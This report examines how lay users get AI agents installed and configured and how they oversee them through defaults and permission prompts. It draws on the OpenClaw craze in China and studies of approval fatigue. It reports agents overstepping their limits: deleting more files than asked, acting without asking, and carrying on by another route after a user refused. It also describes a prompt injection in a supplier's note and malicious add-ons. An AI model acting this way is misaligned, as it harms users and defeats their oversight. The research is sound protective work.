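No survey seems to ask lay users whether they know anyone who could help with an AI agent. The evidence on homophily suggests that people with little education and few contacts are the least likely to know such a person, because their friends and neighbours will tend to be like them, and those groups use AI less.

Family ties partly offset this because they cross generations. In the 2013 Dutch survey, children and grandchildren were the most common helpers, and older people's children and grandchildren today are mostly in the age groups that use chatbots heavily. A 74-year-old with a 45-year-old daughter therefore has a reasonable chance of knowing a chatbot user, even if none of her friends is one. But relatives tend to have similar levels of education and income, so having a younger relative doesn't remove the differences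 between education and income groups. Some older people also have no younger relatives, or don't speak to them.

A relative who uses chatbots may also know little about agents. In Pew's survey, 61% of Americans aged 30 to 49 used chatbots, but only 23% were very confident with them. Relatives who act as helpers are probably more confident than average. Still, a son who asks ChatGPT for recipes may never have connected it to an email account or decided which actions it could take on its own, and he would then be learning about his mother's agent at the same time as she was.

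### Whether the gap closes as generations change

The problem might solve itself as people who never learned to use a computer grow older and people who have used one for decades replace them in retirement. Few UK adults now lack home internet, and most of those who do are over 75. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who use chatbots also roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026.

However, younger people were adopting chatbots at the same time. The gap in use between adults under 30 and those 65 and over was 43 percentage points in both 2024 and 2026. In relative terms the gap narrowed, with the younger group more than four and a half times as likely to use chatbots in 2024 and just under three times as likely in 2026. Pew changed the wording of its question, so small changes between the two years mean little.

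Joan was 49 in 2001, when Hargittai was watching people search for tax forms, and many people her age have had 25 years or more to get used to the web. But only 7% of Europeans aged 65 to 74 use generative AI. That share would be much higher if familiarity with one technology carried over fully to the next.

Youth doesn't guarantee skill either. Hargittai's *Digital Na(t)ives?* (2010) found that young adults who had grown up with digital media still differed in their online abilities, even after accounting for access and experience. *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, a survey of older Americans by Hargittai, Piper and Morris, also found considerable variation in skill. A generation that is more skilled on average will still include many people who need help, and some will lose abilities they once had. ISPreview points out that a stroke or failing sight can make using digital technology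 much harder for a skilled person.

New technology also affects the supply of helpers. For *On the verge of collapse*, Peil (2021) interviewed people and their warm experts about frustrating problems with networked devices. She argues that constant innovation and shorter production cycles have made it harder for any individual to know more than others. She also finds that many problems are specific to one person, and that anonymous strangers in online forums are becoming a more important source of help. Joan's nephew may have spent years learning to remove viruses and repair a wireless connection, but little of that would help him choose among a dot's permission levels.

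Each new kind of product will leave some people needing help, and some of their usual helpers will be beginners too. Generational change will probably reduce the number of people who can't send an email, and Peil acknowledges that people need much less technical expertise than they did in the early days of the internet. An agent that follows instructions in ordinary English may be easier to start using than a computer was in 1995, and a chatbot can explain some of the settings. But products that are easy to start using will also reach more people who have never had to learn how they work.

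### Peer tutors, libraries and other volunteers

People without a capable relative can pay an installer if they have the money. Otherwise they may depend on volunteers. Korpela, Pajula and Hänninen (2023), in *Older Adults Learning Digital Skills Together*, interviewed 21 volunteers in Central Finland, aged 63 to 84, who taught digital skills to people of about their own age. Some tutors saw people individually, usually by appointment in a library, and others sat beside learners in technology courses so that nobody fell behind. People most often wanted help with online banking and government services, and also asked how to install apps or book a doctor's appointment.

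The tutors thought they had an advantage over younger relatives, who worked too fast for older people to follow. This fits the Swedish survey in which half of older people found their warm experts' explanations too fast. The tutors also believed that people felt less embarrassed asking someone their own age. But the researchers interviewed only the three tutors, two of whom had taught in the project that trained them, so the interviews provide no independent measure of whether learners could manage alone afterwards.

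Peer tutoring may suit the parts of oversight that Joan can learn in advance. A tutor could show her how to read a permission prompt, pause the dot and find the record of its work. Asmar and colleagues found that people who used computer rooms and classes, mostly aged 51 to 70, valued them as a way to stop depending on their children. But a tutor she sees once a week can't help with an urgent payment request, and may know nothing about her alarm.

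The available evidence suggests few people use this kind of help. In the 2013 Dutch survey, only 1% of people who had someone to ask named a librarian. Among those who had sought help in the previous three months, the figure was 0.0%. The 2011 survey also recorded 0% for libraries. These figures are old, cover one country and came from online panels, which probably missed some of the people libraries help most. They also may not count volunteers working in a library. Even so, they give little reason to assume that a local library will help people who have no relative to ask. Korpela and colleagues say that peer tutoring is still in very limited use.

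Volunteers also need to know about AI. Sixteen of the 21 Finnish tutors had at least a bachelor's degree, and all owned several devices and used them often, so they may well learn about agents sooner than most people their age. But because skill and education go together, an area with few educated retired people may have trouble finding such tutors, even if many residents need one.

Helsper and Van Deursen thought public centres and libraries could help, but that regular home visits by someone more experienced were likely to be more effective. They doubted that help would reach enough people if they had to seek it out. A regular visitor could sit with Joan and review what the dot had done since the last visit, including the letters it had filed, even if she hadn't noticed anything wrong.

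## Who installs and configures AI agents

In early 2026, thousands of people in China paid strangers to set up OpenClaw, an AI agent that Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that OpenClaw works with a separate AI model, which the user picks from an AI company. OpenClaw connects the model to email, calendars and messaging apps, keeps a memory of its work, and provides instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks. It normally runs on the user's own computer, so somebody has to install it, pay for a model and link the accounts.

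### The OpenClaw craze in China

Downloads of OpenClaw from China rose sharply from late January, according to City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026). Interest soon spread well beyond programmers. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) mentions retirees and housewives who queued to get the software. In *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026), the organiser of an installation party in a Beijing bar said that many people didn't really know what OpenClaw was but worried about not having it.

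By 5 March, people were advertising remote installation for about 300 yuan ($43) and visits for about 500 yuan ($72). Some charged up to 1,000 yuan for a session that included a tutorial and troubleshooting. One installer claimed to have earned 260,000 yuan within days, but that would take 520 visits at 500 yuan each, which seems too many for one person. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, one Beijing programmer's side job grew within weeks to 7,000 orders and more than 100 employees. China Innovation Watch reports over 1,000 orders for the best-selling installation shop on Taobao, a large shopping site.

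Large companies offered the same help for free. One Friday in early March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and engineers from the company's cloud division installed OpenClaw on their laptops. Gordon lists students, retirees and office workers among them. Tencent had a commercial reason to do this. China Innovation Watch points out that, according to Tencent's documentation, the software is free but customers pay for the cloud servers and the use of AI models.

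Relatives probably did a good deal of the installing too, as they had with home computers. News reports mostly cover the queues and the paid strangers, so it's impossible to say how much relatives did.

China's industry ministry warned almost at once, by 5 March, that OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks if they left it in its default state or configured it badly. The national cybersecurity emergency team then listed four hazards, including agents misreading instructions and malicious add-ons stealing data. The authorities restricted OpenClaw on government work computers, and in late March they published advice for individual users as well as companies.

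City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) reports that advertisements offering to remove OpenClaw for 299 yuan appeared less than a week after the craze took off. Demand for removal may have been modest, though. Cao and Jiang's *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* reports that one Shanghai seller charging that price had completed just over ten transactions at the time.

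Cost was the main reason for giving up. Companies charge for AI models by the token, a small unit of text, and an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it works through many steps. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes a technology blogger who estimated that a cheap Chinese model cost 30 to 80 yuan a month for very light use and tens or hundreds of yuan a day for serious work. A suitable computer cost at least another 4,300 yuan.

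Simpler versions arrived during the same weeks. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) describes three that large companies launched in March. Baidu's DuClaw ran on a website and needed no installation. Alibaba's JVS Claw was a phone app for people who couldn't code, and Tencent's QClaw let users instruct the agent in a WeChat chat. Global Voices reports that the official warnings drove many users to these Chinese versions, which seemed safer. At the Beijing bar, one company was selling ready-made agents for $20 a month, while a man at the next table was having the original installed on his laptop.

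### What the installers left behind

Tencent's installers were engineers, but anyone could advertise the service. City News Service describes a former internet operations worker with no technical background who charged 499 yuan for a visit in Beijing. He began offering the service after seeing similar posts online and was soon getting several orders a day. Most of his clients worked in film, media, finance or technology.

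For that price, he linked OpenClaw to the client's GitHub account and to Feishu, a workplace app for messages, calendars and documents, and included a month's use of an AI model. City News Service doesn't report how much of Feishu the agent could read, which default settings he kept, or what would happen when the month ended. Some installers advertised round-the-clock help with setup and debugging, so a client whose agent stopped working could call them. There seem to be no reports of an installer going back to check on an agent that appeared to be working, whereas a relative like Joan's nephew might at least ask about hers when he sees her.

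Nobody appears to have inspected a sample of these paid installations. The nearest evidence comes from Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*. They wrote an add-on called Aegis4All that checks an OpenClaw installation and scores it out of 100, and they tried it on two test machines. The Windows machine scored 62.5 and the Linux machine 58. The Linux installation had these faults, among others:

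- It had no proper access token, the code that stops strangers from controlling the agent.
- It had no sandbox, an enclosed area that limits what the agent can touch on the computer.
- It kept the keys to paid AI services in plain text, where a thief could read them.
- It had no rule about who could send the agent messages.

The researchers devised the scoring themselves, and two test machines aren't enough to establish what hundreds of installers did in people's homes. But several of the faults were settings that nobody had filled in, and an installer with more visits to make could easily leave them blank too.

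Some owners left their agents open to attack. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, cites checks from late March that found about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over at least 15,000 of them using known methods. The part of OpenClaw that receives commands should normally accept connections only from the computer it runs on. Some owners had opened it to the internet deliberately, and others by misconfiguring it or running it on a cloud server.

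These counts are rough. In mid-March, the security company SecurityScorecard found only 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the US, while Tencent alone reportedly had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on its servers. It's therefore unclear what share of users paid an installer. It's also unclear whether paid installations were less secure than the rest.

An installer can set up some protections in only a few minutes. One Shenzhen programmer woke up to a bill of 12,000 yuan (about $1,750) three days after installing OpenClaw, because someone had stolen the key to his AI account. Zheng and colleagues recommend prepaying for a fixed amount of credit and never linking a credit card, so that the service stops when the money runs out. The programmer's case shows that technical skill alone doesn't ensure that people take this precaution.

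Other protections require someone to update the agent after it is installed. In early versions of OpenClaw, a user who clicked on a malicious link could give an attacker full control of the agent. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, but older installations stayed vulnerable until someone updated them. Zheng and colleagues advise users to install security updates immediately but to wait three to five days before installing any others, in case they cause trouble. To follow that advice, the user has to make a backup, read the release notes and work out whether the update is a security update. Someone who needed a stranger to install the program is unlikely to do this every few weeks.

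Better instructions help. The researchers asked ten people with no computing background to check an installation with Aegis4All and fix the problems it found. All ten ran the check and made at least one repair, and six made every repair. The three who found the repair guides confusing were among the four who did not. Participants' confidence in configuring an agent rose from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 but remained the lowest of their eight ratings. Eight of the ten already considered themselves proficient with everyday computing, so people with weaker skills would probably do worse.

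### Copying a colleague's settings

People can also avoid configuring software by copying someone else's setup. In the late 1980s, staff at Project Athena, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could change the fonts, menus, shortcuts and window layouts on their workstations by editing small files. *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (Mackay, 1990) reports interviews with 51 of them, including secretaries, managers and programmers. More than three-quarters had received such files from other people when they joined. Most had made some changes, but only 11% had set up their software thoroughly, and all of these were current or former programmers.

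A few people supplied most of the files. The most skilled programmers left theirs in a shared area for anyone to take, but other staff often found them too complicated. About a fifth of the staff acted as what Mackay calls translators, who talked to their colleagues and made simpler files to suit their colleagues' jobs. Each group usually had only one translator, who had taken on the role without being asked.

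Translators understood what their colleagues needed, but few had technical training, so their files were more likely to contain errors. They were also usually the ones who helped newcomers, so their errors spread. In the administration group, the manager discovered that one translator's files contained mistakes and confused people. She told her staff to ignore the files but never told the translator. Mackay's doctoral thesis, *Users and Customizable Software*, found that the people who first wrote the shared files got little or no feedback on whether the files worked.

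A file that suited its author could also be wrong for other people. In a separate study of software that sorted email by rules, one researcher copied a colleague's entire set of almost 100 rules. He quickly found that they didn't suit his mail and stopped using the software for many months.

Some companies made this help part of somebody's job. Gantt and Nardi (1992), in *Gardeners and Gurus*, interviewed 24 people at seven companies that used computer-aided design software. Three of the companies had official "gardeners", engineers, architects or drafters with time set aside to support their colleagues. When gardeners saw that someone had written a useful file, they tested it and corrected it if necessary before giving it to the group. Gantt and Nardi didn't find the faulty files that Mackay had described, and they attribute this to the gardeners' greater technical skill. However, they relied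 mainly on interviews and did not count errors.

Programmers now share written instructions for AI agents in a similar way. Many coding agents read a plain text file of standing instructions before they start work. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 software projects, examined these files for traces of text shared between projects and text generated by software. Usually only one or two people write a project's instructions, and everyone else who uses the agent on that project works under the rules they chose. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) studied 401 projects that used Cursor, an AI-powered code editor, and found that an average of 1.7 people had worked on the main folder of rules.

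Programmers are better placed than most people to write the instructions in these files, but they still often get them wrong. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and Montandon, 2026) checked 100 popular projects for six common faults. The most frequent fault affected 62% of the files, and 42% had "context bloat", which means they gave the agent too much to read. These faults mostly waste the agent's attention, and they aren't evidence that an agent did any harm.

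Lay users are more likely to install an add-on than write an instruction file. *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems*, by Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, describes how people came to customise software with add-ons that strangers had made and shared online. OpenClaw users can similarly download add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions, from public sites such as ClawHub. Aegis4All is a skill that, if the user agrees, adds 146 lines of safety rules to the agent's instruction files. One group of researchers can therefore configure thousands of agents without ever seeing them.

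Anyone with bad intentions can do the same. Researchers at Snyk, a security company, found critical security problems in 13% of the skills on two popular sites, according to The Wire China. Automatic scanners are an unreliable defence. Zheng and colleagues cite a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% had a flag from only one scanner, and just 0.69% had flags from all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things, but a lay user can't conclude much from one scanner's clean result.

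A bad skill may be able to read a user's email, and the user probably doesn't know who wrote it. The risk was smaller at Project Athena, where a bad file might give a secretary a confusing screen and she could ask its author about it.

### Why default settings matter

The simplest choice is to leave the software as it came. *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991) reports that 63% of the same Project Athena staff gave lack of time as a reason for not changing their software, and 33% said it was too hard. People were most likely to change the software when it was new to them, which was also when they knew least about it. Many then wanted to keep what they had first learned. A poor default can therefore last for years, even after the company improves it for new customers.

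*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes how Spool and his colleagues asked users of an early version of Microsoft Word to send in the file that recorded their settings. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Programmers and designers were the exception, and had often changed more than 40% of the settings.

One of those settings saved the user's work automatically in case the computer crashed. It was off by default, so at least 95% of users went without it. The users Spool's team interviewed assumed there was a good reason, and several said, "Microsoft must know what they are doing." The setting was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, and zero meant off. He expected someone to give him the proper defaults later, but nobody did.

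This was an informal experiment, and other studies found much more customising. Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) report in *User Customization of a Word Processor* that 92% of participants had changed something. The most common changes gave people quicker access to functions they used often, for example by adding a button. At Project Athena, 78% of staff had made some changes. The share of people who change anything depends on the software and on who takes part.

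For AI agents, the important question is whether people change the settings that protect them. A missing button annoys users every day, but automatic saving matters only when the computer crashes, and a limit on an agent's access only when the agent makes a mistake. People therefore have less reason to look for protective settings, even if they readily change others. This is a plausible way to reconcile the two word-processor studies, but neither tested it directly.

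Joan can't tell from the settings screen whether OpenAI chose her dot's starting permissions with someone like her in mind, though she may well assume it did. If she never changes them, the company has in effect decided for her, as it has for most of its other customers.

### A lasting need for helpers or a temporary gap?

The OpenClaw craze may show that ordinary people still depend on intermediaries for new technology, as they did with home computers. People who couldn't set up the agent queued for engineers' help or paid strangers to come and install it, and some later paid again to have it removed. The largest installation business took 7,000 orders. This demand suggests that written instructions or a chatbot's advice weren't enough.

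It's less clear how many of these people were lay users. *Examining Users’ Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework*, a 2026 survey of 436 OpenClaw users, found that 59% had a postgraduate degree and only 11% were 45 or older. The researchers recruited people through a survey platform and online AI communities, so the sample probably missed many of the retirees in Tencent's queue. But the Beijing installer's clients were also mostly professionals who wanted the agent for work. Others were only curious, and a blogger at the Beijing bar thought at least half the people there would never use OpenClaw because it was too technical.

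The craze could also have been temporary, lasting only until companies turned an exciting invention into a convenient product. They started to do so within weeks, and the agents that Americans can now buy from Meta, OpenAI and Google need no installer. Roughly 2.5 million people used Muse on a typical day in October, about fifty times the number of active OpenClaw installations that SecurityScorecard found in the US in March. The two figures measure different things seven months apart, but the difference is so large that most private users almost certainly get an agent that needs no installer.

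The second explanation is more convincing for installation. It is much weaker for configuration, because a company can install an agent without knowing what its customer keeps in her accounts:

| Job | OpenClaw on the user's own computer | Agent on a supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the software to run | User or installer | Supplier |
| Installing security updates | User or installer | Supplier |
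| Keeping running costs down | User or installer | Supplier, if the subscription has a fixed price |
| Choosing which accounts and files it can reach | User, perhaps with the installer | User |
| Deciding what it can do without a permission prompt | User or installer, or the default | Supplier's default, unless the user changes it |

A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that QClaw, Tencent's packaged version of OpenClaw, permanently erased dozens of documents when he asked it to organise his files into two folders. The lost documents included reports he had written for clients. Tencent had made the agent easy to install, but it couldn't know which files he hadn't backed up. He could have protected them by giving the agent a copy of the folder, but he would have had to anticipate the mistake.

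He concluded that he would never again use an agent that had to be installed on his computer. An agent in the cloud can't erase files on a laptop it can't access, but it can still delete email or documents in any account the user connects. Engineers at ByteDance's cloud division, cited by Caixin Global, warn that moving OpenClaw to the cloud doesn't remove the risks unless the company also isolates each agent and keeps records of what it does. Zheng and colleagues also cite tests of OpenClaw and five related products, including QClaw, which found significant security weaknesses in all six. The tests date from the first half of 2026 and don't cover dots, Muse or Spark.

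Easy installation also makes people less likely to involve a helper. The man who charged 499 yuan may have known little about security, but he had to find out which accounts his client wanted to connect. A nephew setting up OpenClaw for his aunt would have to ask her the same thing, and might then suggest leaving out the account that receives her pension letters. Joan created her dot without help, so her nephew may not know she has one.

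## How users decide what an agent may do

Joan's dot came with permissions that OpenAI had chosen. When those settings neither allow nor forbid an action, she decides through a permission prompt. The prompt protects her only if the agent asks before acting, the prompt describes the action accurately, she judges it well, and the software follows her decision.

### What the agent proposes

Prompts matter because agents sometimes propose things their users don't want. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, lost or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 of these cases. Some agents pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked them to archive. Others did more than the user asked, such as one that was told to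 delete only the files it had created but deleted all of the project's code.

An agent may also act without asking the user first. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. One was ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the AI model operates a web browser on a remote computer. They found no permission settings for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail in it without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do this in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmation of "high-impact actions" among the safeguards. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI doesn't count opening an inbox as high-impact, though a user might.

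### What the prompt describes

Some requests are easy for a lay user to judge. In an experiment described below, a simulated assistant asked permission to buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Anyone can decide whether using the lounge is worth $25 to them.

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request that most lay users couldn't judge. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word with another in a file. Codex asked for permission to run one long line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the result. The user could also allow the editing command, "sed -i", without being asked again. The request was harmless, but Joan would have no way to tell. She also wouldn't know that "sed -i" can rewrite other files.

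Short requests can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine to a programmer but runs whatever code is in the file.

Agents for private users mostly describe their actions in ordinary English, which removes much of this difficulty. But a clear description can still leave out the important part. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse. The prompt for Joan's internet contract could likewise be accurate but omit the landline.

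Better prompts do help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
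| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people used each version, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description. Half a minute is reasonable for one decision about a phone contract, but few people would spend that long on every request from an agent that asks throughout the day.

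### How carefully people judge

Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with a few reports in both groups. The study covers only cases that people made public, so it can't show how often review fails or how much harm people prevented by refusing permission. It suggests that people stop reviewing because a single coding session can produce hundreds of prompts. Some users turn the prompts off altogether.

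People who face many prompts stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

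Anthropic also reports a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default, first in Claude Code and then, from late October, in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It therefore had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on a practice project, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

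Automated review can also miss actions that go further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind by Claude. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A person who asks an agent to tidy something up hasn't necessarily agreed to every way of doing it.

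Many software practitioners say they don't read AI agents' permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

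People may misreport their own habits, and the real figures could well be worse. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence by following people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%. The study also found that scrutiny declined.

Technical skill doesn't protect people from approval fatigue. Teaching Joan to read approval prompts might help her understand them, but it wouldn't keep her attentive through fifty requests.

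Joan would not necessarily approve 97% of requests or do worse than a programmer. Programmers often work to a deadline and see far more prompts than she is likely to. She might get three a day, about shopping and bills, which she understands well. On the other hand, she has given her agent access that many programmers would refuse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 59% said they would never let an agent into their email or other personal information. They were mostly thinking of coding agents, which rarely need that access, but Joan first asked her dot to sort her email.

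People may also be more likely to miss unsafe requests when those requests are rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers refused 45% of those even with the short description. Anthropic's testers saw one unsafe request among many harmless prompts, and most of them approved it. The studies differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But people probably look less closely for something they rarely find, and if so, a more reliable agent's remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

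### Whether the software obeys

Joan's answer protects her only if the software enforces it. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it sometimes created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but anyone who chose that setting would expect to be asked first.

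They found a different problem in Claude Cowork. Once a user had given it access to a folder, they could find no way to withdraw that access within the app. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were the computer's own security settings, where available, or uninstalling the app.

Refusing one action may not stop an agent from doing the same thing another way. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to the commands it could run on the computer, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in tool could read it with a command. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had refused several requests from Codex. It eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the user couldn't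 tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

An instruction in a chat gives even less protection than a setting, because the agent may ignore it. In 28 of the 290 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. So Joan's dot may not always check with her first, even if she tells it to.

Researchers have proposed many better permission systems. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 of them, dating from 2024 to 2026, and identified these common aims:

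- The user should have little work to do. Twelve of the systems try to achieve this, for example by accepting rules in ordinary English or predicting what the user would allow.
- The rules should have a precise, formal definition, so that the software doesn't have to guess what they mean. Eleven systems do this.
- Enforcement should be predictable, so that the same action always gets the same answer. Twelve systems do this, mostly with ordinary software instead of an AI model.

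None of the 21 fully achieved all these aims. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, which would matter to Joan if she allowed something in a hurry. Commercial agents were generally better at this, despite the problem in Cowork. But they tended to offer a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that the user had little control over.

Some of these findings are already out of date because products change quickly. For example, Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance in an ordinary chat, but OpenAI now offers the levels of permission described earlier. Some prompts also include a button marked "Allow low-risk actions". Like "Always allow", this button covers later actions, though Joan may think she is answering a question about one email.

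### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules ought to help with approval fatigue, because people can decide once, when they have time to think. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this in August with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, travel plans and a trip to the airport, in a session that took about 11 minutes.

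The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying the lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages.

One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 had help from an AI reviewer, which allowed eight of the necessary actions and passed the other ten requests to the user, including all seven for unrequested actions. This reviewer couldn't block anything itself, unlike the one in Anthropic's test.

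The remaining 35 people began by writing a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. The assistant automatically took the few actions outside these categories, such as adding the trip to a calendar.

| Average per person | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
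|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. Most of the useful work got done under every method. People who approved every action let through 94% of the necessary ones, 97% got through with automated review, and Yan reports that completion was also high with rules. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but the experiment didn't show that they reliably saved time.

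The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group, users had clicked "Allow" for 133, and the other 15 went ahead automatically.

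The approval rates aren't quite comparable, because the strictest people in the rules group had chosen "never" and saw no prompt. But the difference remains when everyone is included. The assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules (54%) and 12 of the 34 who judged every action (35%). The experiment can't show why, but perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already been careful.

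An unrequested action isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people who judged everything let the assistant phone the airport, and they may have thought it was a good idea. Still, some people went against what they had said before the simulation, when Yan asked everyone which kinds of action they would allow. People in the rules group later saw 56 prompts for actions like those they had said should never happen, and approved 24.

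The money and messages weren't real, and one short session can't show how people would use rules over months. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group near the end, though the result was similar without them. The difference between rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rules and automated review didn't.

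If Joan never changes a setting, her situation is closest to that of the group asked to approve every action. These people saw only 18 prompts, all in plain English, so jargon and long-term fatigue can't easily explain why they approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. All three groups reported feeling in control.

### Rules that a helper could write

A helper might write firmer rules than the people in Yan's experiment did. Joan's nephew, for example, could work with her at Christmas to change some of those "ask first" answers to a definite yes or no. No experiment seems to have tested this yet, so the argument for it depends on reasoning about what rules can and can't do.

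Rules suit limits that stay the same whatever Joan wants that day. The clearest example is a spending cap. Her nephew can base it on how much she can afford to lose, which changes slowly, and software can easily check a price against it. A rule can also stop the agent from permanently deleting email, since Joan will rarely need that done and can always do it herself.

Some suppliers already impose limits like these on all users. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, its browser agent can't make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete messages, whatever mode the user chooses. These limits would stop the agent from spending Joan's money, but she would have to order the kettle herself.

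A spending cap also doesn't separate the purchases she wants from those she doesn't. In Yan's simulation, the user had asked for the $35 ride but not for the $12 insurance or the $25 lounge pass. Any cap high enough for the ride would have let through both of the others. The cap limits how much a mistake can cost, but somebody still has to decide whether each purchase is a mistake. A cap on single purchases also won't stop the dot from making ten of them. Her nephew could give the dot a separate prepaid card with a small balance, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent.

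Rules work badly when the right answer depends on what Joan wants at the moment. She may be happy for the dot to accept most lunch invitations from her sister, but not in a week when they have quarrelled. If her nephew writes "always", the dot will accept an invitation she would have refused. If he writes "never", she has to answer every invitation herself, and if he writes "ask first", she still has to decide on each one. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

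More specific rules can avoid some of these problems. The nephew might let the dot confirm appointments with her doctor but make it ask about everything else. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules, for instance after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or habit. A helper could ask Joan which approvals she meant. Claude in Chrome, for example, keeps a list of the sites a user has always allowed and a history of permissions, which the two of them could review together.

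Someone or something also has to recognise when a rule applies. In a separate test, Yan had an AI model sort 120 software tools into categories by their descriptions, then simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered. Yan had deliberately included difficult tools, so failures may be rarer in everyday use. Even so, a ban on "sharing private information" will always be harder to apply than a limit of $50.

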